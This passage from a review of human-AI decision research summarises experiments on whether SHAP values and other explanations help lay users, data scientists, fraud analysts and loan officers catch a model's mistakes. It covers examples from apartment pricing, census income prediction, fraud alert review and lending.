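When 80 per cent of the advice is right and both mistakes cost the same, $\beta^*$ is 4. With the lender's costs of £500 and £2,000, it falls to 1. Participants who earn the same bonus for every correct answer therefore have an incentive to override the advice less often than the lender would want.

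Finally, the experiment needs enough cases in which the model's advice is wrong. In the worked example, the reviewer catches six of 20 errors without explanations and four of 20 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 30 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 300 such cases per group. That means about 1,500 decisions per group if the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and about 6,000 if it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Researchers would need more if each reviewer decided many cases, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

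## Experiments with lay users and data scientists

In experiments with lay people and data scientists, feature attributions have rarely helped people catch more of a model's mistakes, and some explanations made people more willing to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. Explanations have worked better when people could check them by eye or had learned beforehand how the model worked. Most of the evidence comes from other models or other kinds of data, and few experiments tested the setup a lender would use, in which someone decides cases from a table with the help of Shapley values for a boosted-tree model.

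### Apartment prices with the model in view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. The data were tabular, with eight features per apartment, but the model was a linear regression rather than boosted trees. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or all eight.

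To test whether people could catch a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced this apartment far too high. Anyone who saw the model's weights could have worked this out. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

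Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it in that sense. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than other participants did. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model made better estimates than people without one, and they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions. On a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model made the best estimates, and those who saw the weights made the worst.

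The harm disappeared when the researchers changed the procedure. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and seeing the weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the price more, whether or not they could see the weights. Among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights again did worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

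These results are a warning about transparent models, but apply less directly to attributions. A SHAP chart for the three-bathroom apartment would have shown a large bar for bathrooms, which might have drawn attention to the problem. Participants also received a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to study the weights.

### Shapley values for income predictions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested an arrangement closer to a lender's. Their participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age, occupation and weekly hours. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the model as an ensemble of boosted trees. Participants made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the model's. They earned five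 cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

The first experiment had 72 participants and tested a confidence figure, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. Participants who saw this figure adopted the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, while those who didn't see it did so about equally often at every level of confidence. But the figure didn't make final decisions more accurate. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so knowing when to doubt the model didn't help them find a better answer.

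The second experiment replaced the confidence figure with a bar chart of Shapley values. The researchers thought that a chart without any strong contributions might warn people that the model was unsure. But people who saw the bars were no more selective than people who saw only the prediction, and their final decisions were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

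In the first experiment, the researchers gave half of the participants advice from a second model, trained without marital status, the most important feature. These participants had that information and were told that the model did not use it, but this made little difference to how they used the advice. Leaving out marital status had reduced the model's accuracy only from 84 to 83 per cent, so the extra information could have helped only a little. Other information that a model lacks, such as a letter about an applicant's new job, could be much more useful.

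### Four kinds of explanation for a loan decision

A more recent experiment used loan applications. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people, most of whom had little experience of lending, to accept or reject eight applications. The model was a random forest trained on a public table of 614 loan requests with 11 features. One group had no advice. Another saw the model's recommendation, its confidence and its accuracy on test data. The other four groups saw all of this and one kind of explanation:

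- three similar past applications
- a bar chart of SHAP values
- an if-then rule that covered the case
- three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have changed the recommendation.

Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it made no significant difference under the strict threshold they had set in advance. The effect of counterfactuals narrowly missed the same threshold. In a later exploratory analysis, counterfactuals appeared to improve accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand than the SHAP chart.

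It isn't clear how the counterfactuals helped. Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct advice, but their accuracy estimates seem to fit with counterfactuals helping mostly when the advice was wrong. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, so each group made about 144 decisions with wrong advice, all about the same three applications. That is about half the roughly 300 decisions needed for a reliable comparison, and a single unusual application could have produced the result.

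The confidence figure had a much clearer effect. High confidence multiplied the odds that a participant would agree with the model by about 3.4. But across the eight applications, only two of the four high-confidence recommendations were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. The researchers had chosen the cases to include many mistakes, so these rates are weak evidence of the model's general accuracy. The experiment does show that people will follow a confidence figure even when it is a poor guide.

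### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model and an average person were about equally accurate, so that people had a fair chance of improving on the model. In many earlier studies the model was much more accurate than the participants, who could do well just by agreeing with it. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The models were neural networks working on text, so the results are only indirect evidence about boosted trees.

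The researchers recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 for each version of each task. Every group that received advice also saw the model's confidence, so the researchers could measure what an explanation added beyond that. For reviews, the basic explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's advice and confidence reached 89 per cent. Adding highlighted words didn't improve accuracy, which was 88 per cent, and brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. Explanations written by a person didn't help significantly more than automatic ones.

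The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations mainly persuaded people to agree with the model. The book reviews were an exception, because when the model was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation were 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only the model's confidence. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, which may have made them more sceptical of the explanations.

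The confidence figure was hard to improve on because it was already a good guide to the model's mistakes. The model was wrong about eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those were among the 25 it was less confident about. Someone who ignored the highlighted words and reread only those 25 could have caught all but one of the errors.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Data scientists should be better than lay people at using attributions, and they usually have more time. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they could find faults in a model before release. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced at work, then built those problems into a census income dataset and an exercise based on it.

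Eleven data scientists at a large technology company took part. Five used SHAP charts for a LightGBM model, and six used the plots of an additive model like the EBM. The two models were almost equally accurate. Participants could explore the data and had a printed tutorial on their tool.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average | 4 |
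| Duplicate categories | Split federal workers among three names for the same thing | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Old data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified cases | 8 |

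The first four problems were faults in the data, and the participants noticed them only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as noticing. The researchers also asked directly about the affected features, but seven of the eleven participants still missed the false ages after a question about how age related to income. Nearly all the participants doubted that data from 1994 would still apply, but they could have raised that doubt without seeing a chart.

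The false ages produced a sharp peak in predicted income at age 38. One participant who used the additive model wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another, who used SHAP, found the same pattern in a separate test on the data, concluded that nothing was wrong, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. The test showed only that the model had learned the data, including the false ages. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

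Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw correct charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. This second group had less confidence in the model than the first, but they were no more likely to mention a suspicion about it and rated it about as ready for deployment. Some respondents invented reasons for what they saw. One explained that widowed people would earn more because they were more likely to inherit.

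Only 5.6 per cent of respondents could accurately describe what the scores in an individual explanation meant, and 55 per cent misunderstood them completely. Respondents who used the additive model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. Respondents with more machine-learning experience also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

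Every participant in both studies had a tool, so the results can't show whether the charts made people better or worse at finding faults. They do show that most people checking a chart can miss a fault that is plainly visible in it. A firm that relies on SHAP charts to find leaked labels or wrong signs should also run automatic checks for duplicates and suspicious peaks.

More accurate attributions might not be enough to help people understand a model. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to learn how a simulated classifier sorted line graphs from explanations that highlighted sections of each graph. People predicted the classifier's decisions less well when only 70 per cent of the highlighting was in the right place. But even when all of it was correct, and after 20 practice cases with feedback, only some of them predicted much better than chance.

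### Where explanations improved decisions

Some of the best-known results in favour of explanations come from tasks in which the model was much more accurate than the people. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right about 51 per cent of the time and the model 87 per cent. Explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the model's. When the model is this much better, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the explanations also made people accept more of the model's wrong advice.

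Other results can't be dismissed in this way. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared AI advice with and without explanations in a task where people inspected 200 product images for defects. Participants who saw explanations performed better and took no longer, about 4.5 seconds per image in both groups. People could check for defects by eye, as they could check the mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments.

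Explanations can also teach people about a model before they use it. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could hand any case over to an AI model. Those who first received an explanation of the model's overall logic became better at judging their own ability to do the task, and they handed over cases more often and more effectively. A lender could try something similar by teaching loan officers what its model considers and leaves out, without producing a chart for each applicant.

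Some evidence also supports attributions on tabular data. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Wang and Yin in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it at the right times. When participants knew something about the subject, feature contributions met more of these goals than other explanations did.

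In all of these cases, people could check the explanation or the model against something, such as a picture, a path or their own knowledge. Crowd workers who look at a stranger's census record have very little to check against. Loan officers are probably in between, since they know about lending and have the applicant's documents but can't know whether the loan will be repaid.

### What the meta-analyses found

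A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which makes it less dependent on the quirks of any one task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly

$$g=\frac{\text{average with person and AI together}-\text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

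People working with AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second gap was similar for decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. They cite an experiment in which people alone identified 81 per cent of birds correctly and the AI alone 73 per cent, while together they reached 90 per cent.

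These figures measure overall performance, so they don't show how many of the model's errors people caught. The analysis of explanations also mostly compares separate experiments, and those with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that adding explanations to advice improved performance slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation had no significant effect by itself. A lender should therefore be wary of a single study that reports a large benefit, and of claims that one style of chart is generally best.

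In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, published in September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found more optimistic results. They recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case, which happened in only ten papers. Among results with explanations, the effect size g was 0.30 with this feedback and −0.31 without it. People may need to see when explained advice is wrong before they can use explanations well.

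The evidence for this is still weak. The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment varied only the feedback. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and their participants beat both the model and people working alone. But they did so with or without explanations, so a positive figure doesn't prove that the explanations helped. Zhang and colleagues also gave feedback after every case, and the few participants who saw Shapley values showed no benefit.

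Feedback would be hard to give in lending, because outcomes take a long time to arrive and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could instead train officers on old loans with known outcomes, but these would include only applicants it had approved.

### Changing the interface

Several experiments suggest that changing when and how people receive advice may matter more than improving the chart. In the apartment experiments, asking people to decide before they saw the advice removed the harm from visible weights. Deciding first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements to make people think. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. But deciding first isn't enough to make attributions useful, since Zhang and colleagues'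 participants also decided first and attributions didn't help them.

Warning people about unusual cases is another promising change, because it draws their attention to the case itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to detect such cases. A lender could flag applicants who are unlike its past borrowers, whatever model produces the score. But the apartment experiment tested the warning under favourable conditions, because the researchers wrote it themselves and knew which apartments would mislead the model. An automatic warning would raise false alarms, and reviewers might learn to ignore it.

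A firm can also show people an explanation without a recommendation, so that they have to reach their own conclusion. In a nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, which Cau and Spano summarise, this helped people learn, especially those who enjoy demanding mental work. It would be hard to do with a full SHAP chart because, as Zhang and colleagues note, people can work out the recommendation from the bars. A lender would have to leave out the sizes of the bars or show only a few features.

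Bansal and colleagues showed people evidence for both possible answers when the model's confidence was low, and only for the model's answer when its confidence was high. In the low-confidence cases, people agreed with the model less often than when they saw only the evidence for its answer. Their final accuracy didn't improve significantly, because people who doubt a recommendation still have to find the right answer themselves.

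Showing the model's confidence takes less work than any of these, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it helped people decide when to follow the model's advice. It would be much less useful in a review queue, where the scores are already similar. A lender should also check that the confidence is calibrated for the cases its reviewers see, because Cau and Spano's participants followed high-confidence advice even when the confidence was misleading.

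Written analysis from a language model hasn't clearly helped either. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added such analyses to a model's recommendations and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance, whether people saw the analyses all at once or one at a time.

Showing people similar past cases as explanations has had mixed results. It didn't significantly improve accuracy in Cau and Spano's loan experiment. In an income-prediction experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Cau and Spano also describe, similar cases made people more accurate when the advice was right. In an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, people shown similar cases were more likely than those shown other explanations to follow confident but wrong advice. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that typical cases are easier to understand than a long list of contributions, but they didn't test this in a new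 experiment.

The loan experiment's design may have limited how useful similar cases could be. Cau and Spano showed participants the model's predictions for the three past applications, rather than whether the borrowers repaid. For an applicant with a high debt-to-income ratio and a short time in the job, the most similar of the eight loans are A, B and C. The model gives all three the same high risk, so its predictions would make refusal look clearly correct. The outcomes would show that one of the three borrowers repaid.

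## Experiments with professional reviewers

Attributions have not reliably helped professional fraud reviewers make better decisions, and some versions have made reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. These experiments were too small to rule out a moderate improvement in catching the model's errors. In field research on lending, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons helped when they also had plenty of other information about the applicant.

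### Students checking alerts

In alert processing, a model flags a case and a person decides whether the flag is right. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested students on this task before anyone had tested fraud analysts on it.

In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest was right to predict that certain people had high incomes. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with the model's score and then with SHAP values as well. Their accuracy was 59 per cent without SHAP values and 61 per cent with them. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter, showed that the true difference was less than 5 percentage points. This is stronger evidence that SHAP values made little difference than an ordinary null result, which may only mean that the experiment was too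 small to detect an effect.

The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate students, and a model that predicted school pupils' results in mathematics. It also found no significant difference, but the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP values could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them.

The SHAP values did affect what people noticed. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw them mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. But pointing people to a feature helps them catch an error only if the feature is related to the error.

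### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer. All the payments had scores in the uncertain middle range, which the retailer normally sends to human reviewers. The model was a type of random forest, which TreeSHAP can explain just as it explains boosted trees.

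The analysts first saw only the payment details, then the details and the score, and finally the six largest feature contributions as well. These contributions came from TreeSHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. LIME fits a simple model to altered copies of the case, while TreeInterpreter calculates each feature's contribution along the case's path down each tree.

With the details alone, the analysts were right 62 per cent of the time. The score made them faster but reduced their accuracy to 51 per cent, about the same as tossing a coin, because the researchers had chosen a sample in which half of the payments were fraudulent. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 57 and 60 per cent, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The gain with TreeSHAP was 9 points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 18.

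In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) retested the same three analysts in a more realistic setting. Only 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real queue, and the analysts could pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments. Two new conditions used fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

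The researchers also measured how much of the possible revenue wrong decisions lost. They estimated that blocking a good payment costs 0.8 times its value, from a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much. Approving a fraud costs three times its value. If $B$ is the total value of the good payments blocked, $A$ the value of the frauds approved and $V$ the value of all good payments, then

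$$\text{share of revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\,B+3\,A}{4\,V}$$

The 4 stands for the sale and expected future purchases. With these costs, the threshold rule for a calibrated score would block any payment with a fraud probability above 21 per cent.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79 |
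| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 58 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62 |

No explanation significantly improved on the score alone by any of these measures, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones, even though the analysts rated the quality of their information much lower.

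Accuracy was a poor guide to the retailer's interests. The analysts were most accurate with LIME and also lost the most revenue with it, because they blocked fewer good payments but missed more fraud. Approving every payment would have been 85 per cent accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any of the seven conditions.

The times also need careful interpretation because they include ten minutes for every case passed to a senior colleague. The share of these cases fell from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent when the analysts saw the score, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts also saw TreeSHAP first and the fake explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. One analyst said in an interview that skipping explanations that didn't make sense made reviewing much faster.

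### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues write that explanations significantly improved accuracy in the 2021 experiment, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain was not significant. Explanations therefore had no proven benefit over the score in either experiment. But the score itself lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by 6 in the second.

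The share of payments that were fraudulent explains some of the difference in accuracy. Missing a large share of the fraud lowers accuracy much more when half of the payments are fraudulent than when 15 per cent are. One can use the error rates from the first experiment to estimate what its accuracy would have been with 15 per cent fraud.

| What the analysts saw | 2021, as reported | 2021, adjusted to 15% fraud | 2022 |
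|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62% | 77% | 77% |
| Details and score | 51% | 72% | 82% |
| With TreeSHAP | 60% | 79% | 82% |

After this adjustment, the experiments' results are close for the details alone and differ by only 3 points with TreeSHAP. The 2021 figure for the score alone is the odd one, at 10 points lower than in 2022. Explanations looked helpful in the first experiment mainly because they were compared with the score alone, where the analysts had done so badly.

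Measuring revenue would not have removed that apparent benefit. If good and fraudulent payments were worth the same on average, the 2021 error rates would imply a loss of about 14 per cent of revenue with the score alone and 12 per cent with TreeSHAP. The analysts must have used the score differently in 2022. A queue with far more fraud than usual may have confused them in 2021, or they may have become better at using the score since then. The researchers changed several things at once and tested the same three people, so nobody can tell which change mattered most.

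The new measure did change the conclusion about the score. In 2022 the score significantly improved accuracy, but mostly because reviewers blocked fewer good payments, which is the cheaper mistake. Lost revenue fell by 0.6 points, which was not significant.

### Eight versions of the Shapley value

The largest of these studies appeared in April 2026. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants to test whether the choice of Shapley value matters to the people who use it. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, although many of the others knew a lot about machine learning. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The study found no benefit from explanations, and Feedzai would have little reason to invent that result because it sells explanations to its customers.

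The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. The scores came from logistic regression or LightGBM. Participants saw the score, the applicant's or patient's data and, except in the control condition, a bar chart of the four largest contributions with reason codes. They decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The explanations were always displayed the same way, so only the method of filling in unknown features differed between them.

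The table shows odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no change from the condition without an explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across all explanations.

| How unknown features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
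| From background cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From background cases, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| By conditioning on the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. If reviewers gave the top confidence rating to half of their decisions without an explanation, they would give it to about 60 per cent with one of these three.

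The neural network that estimated the Shapley values was also least accurate for two of those three versions. Its top feature matched KernelSHAP's only 63 per cent of the time when it conditioned on known features, and 53 per cent of the time for altered cases. People became more confident after seeing the charts, even though the top feature shown was often not the one the method should have given.

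The strongest predictor of a reviewer's mistake was a mistake by the model. Each one-unit increase in the score error, the distance between the model's score and the true outcome, multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.19. For a reviewer with an 80 per cent chance of being right, a one-unit increase would reduce that chance to 43 per cent.

This doesn't prove that the score misled them. Both the model and a reviewer working alone could get a case wrong when a stolen card is used for an ordinary purchase, and the study had no condition without the score to separate the two explanations. Reviewers seemed to have some sense that these cases were difficult, because their confidence also fell as the score error rose, with an odds ratio of 0.80. A firm could therefore ask for a second opinion whenever a reviewer reports low confidence.

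The study could easily have missed useful effects on accuracy. For the usual method of filling in features from background cases, the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.53 to 1.09. If reviewers were right 75 per cent of the time without an explanation, that interval would put their accuracy with one between 61 and 77 per cent. When each feature is drawn separately, the range is 71 to 84 per cent. The study also included only five professionals, too few to show whether particular versions help them more than they help other people.

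Oliveira e Silva and colleagues don't report whether explanations had a different effect when the model was wrong. An explanation that helped people catch errors but also led them to reject good advice could have an odds ratio of 1. So could one that persuaded people to accept all advice, as happened with some text explanations in experiments with lay people. The researchers have released the 3,735 reviews, so someone could test this without running a new experiment. Until then, the reviewers' higher confidence suggests a risk of over-reliance but doesn't measure it.

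### Null results when errors are rare

When the model is rarely wrong, the share of errors people catch can change a lot while overall accuracy barely moves. Suppose 5 per cent of the advice is wrong and explanations raise the share of errors caught from 20 to 40 per cent. If nothing else changes, accuracy rises by only 1 point. Even the equivalence test by Weerts and colleagues does not rule out a real benefit. If a fifth of the alerts were wrong, an accuracy gain of up to 5 points could come from raising the share of errors caught by up to 25 points.

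The 2022 fraud experiment gives more direct evidence because its results include the share of frauds caught. But each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The share caught was 11 points lower with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, with a plausible range from 27 points lower to 5 points higher. So a large benefit from TreeSHAP is unlikely in that queue, but a small benefit or a serious loss is possible. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 2,500 payments per condition, five times as many as the experiment had.

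A review queue also leaves out the model's most confident mistakes. This retailer automatically approved payments with scores below 500 out of 1,000, so a fraud with a score of 100 would usually not reach an analyst. The payments analysts saw had middling scores and no firm recommendation to override. These experiments therefore test whether attributions help people decide uncertain cases, a narrower question than whether they help people catch errors.

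### Gains that may have other causes

Some professionals have done better with a system that includes explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerously low oxygen during surgery with a model's predictions and SHAP values than with their own judgement alone. The experiment had no condition with only the model's predictions, so the improvement could have come entirely from those predictions.

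The same problem affects a one-month live trial. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The system combined a new detection model with explanations written by a language model. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61 to more than 89 per cent, while the monthly number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. The three analysts said the explanations made reviewing easier and pointed out warning signs they might not normally monitor. But the new model selected better cases before the analysts read any explanations, so the higher share of worthwhile alerts is mainly evidence of better detection.

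Other studies asked professionals which explanations they preferred. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals gave higher ratings to explanations that traced a path between transactions than to lists of features. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), expert underwriters preferred explanations from a language model trained for mortgage decisions to those from a version without that training. Such ratings can help a firm write clearer explanations, but they are weak evidence of better decisions, since the fraud analysts in the 2022 study became more confident with LIME and TreeInterpreter but performed no better.

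### Lending, where reviewers had more to go on

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from real loan decisions. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. The researchers varied how much information the human evaluators received and whether they saw the machine's explanations. Evaluators who had only the extra information or only the explanations did not improve on the machine's decisions. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone. The gap between men and women also shrank. According to the researchers, the combination made evaluators rethink cases and connect facts they had overlooked.

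*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) used the same kind of design, giving evaluators limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone, by an amount that varied between the four conditions. Evaluators were better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm if it seemed to contradict itself, for example by giving reasons that treated an applicant's employment as both stable and risky.

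In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu explains that seeing the algorithm's rationale barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but made their disagreements more selective. The gains came from a small number of cases. Evaluators corrected wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of bad loans, though too much disagreement made decisions worse. An explanation that helps people catch errors should produce this pattern.

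These results deserve more weight than preference ratings because the evaluators were working on real applications. Lu and Zhang worked on both papers, though, so the results are not fully independent, and the designs are so similar that the papers may draw on the same data. The explanations may not have been SHAP charts, so a lender can't assume that SHAP charts would have the same effect.

The contrast with fraud review fits the idea that explanations help people who have other information to check them against. A loan evaluator with a detailed file can notice that the algorithm's reason conflicts with another fact. A simple list of the model's inputs might provide some of the same benefit. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. Telling them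 which inputs the algorithm considered helped them judge when their own information justified a different answer.

### What happens when loan officers override a model

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2 per cent more profit than human underwriting and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The experiment compared the algorithm with people, but many lenders want to know what people add to an algorithm's advice.

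*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. The lender's system uses XGBoost among other methods and draws on more than 20,000 variables. An officer receives its recommendation, interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, and sets the final terms.

The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the lender had followed the system. Most of the difference arose because the officers approved credit lines that were 27 per cent larger on average. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the system's terms. The officers reduced the profit on about 43 per cent of loans.

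Officers added more value when their notes contained facts that would be hard for the system to record, such as support from the borrower's family or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they had personal ties to the borrower, were behind on their approval targets, or were working at peak hours. They also did worse after asking for financial data that the system had already processed. An attribution or a list of inputs could discourage such requests by showing officers what the score already covers, but the study didn't test explanations.

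The data provide little evidence on whether officers catch bad loans before the lender makes them, because the sample contains only approved loans. The company told the researchers that its officers rarely reject an application that the system has approved. They sometimes approve applications that it has rejected. These overrides can correct wrongful rejections, but they don't stop loans to risky borrowers whom the system has approved.

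Other lenders' experience suggests that some discretion is worth keeping. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which suppliers decided how much credit to give business customers. Those with more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendations reduced their credit risk more. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that bankers at a European savings bank did not make an AI's investment advice worse by overriding it unnecessarily.

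An unusual number in a borrower's finances can also prompt a loan officer to look for information that the model lacks. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) found that a machine-learning model was much better than loan officers at using financial data. But the officers took unusual items, such as a large jump in cash flow, as a sign to ask the borrower more questions. Attributions could serve the same purpose if a large one led the officer to question the borrower.

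Officers may also make fewer of those calls as models improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua develops a mathematical model in which better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a very accurate system can lead to worse joint decisions than a less accurate one. The study tests this prediction with 181 professional recruiters reviewing 44 résumés. The same incentive exists in lending, since checking a payslip catches a mistake less often when the lending model makes fewer of them.
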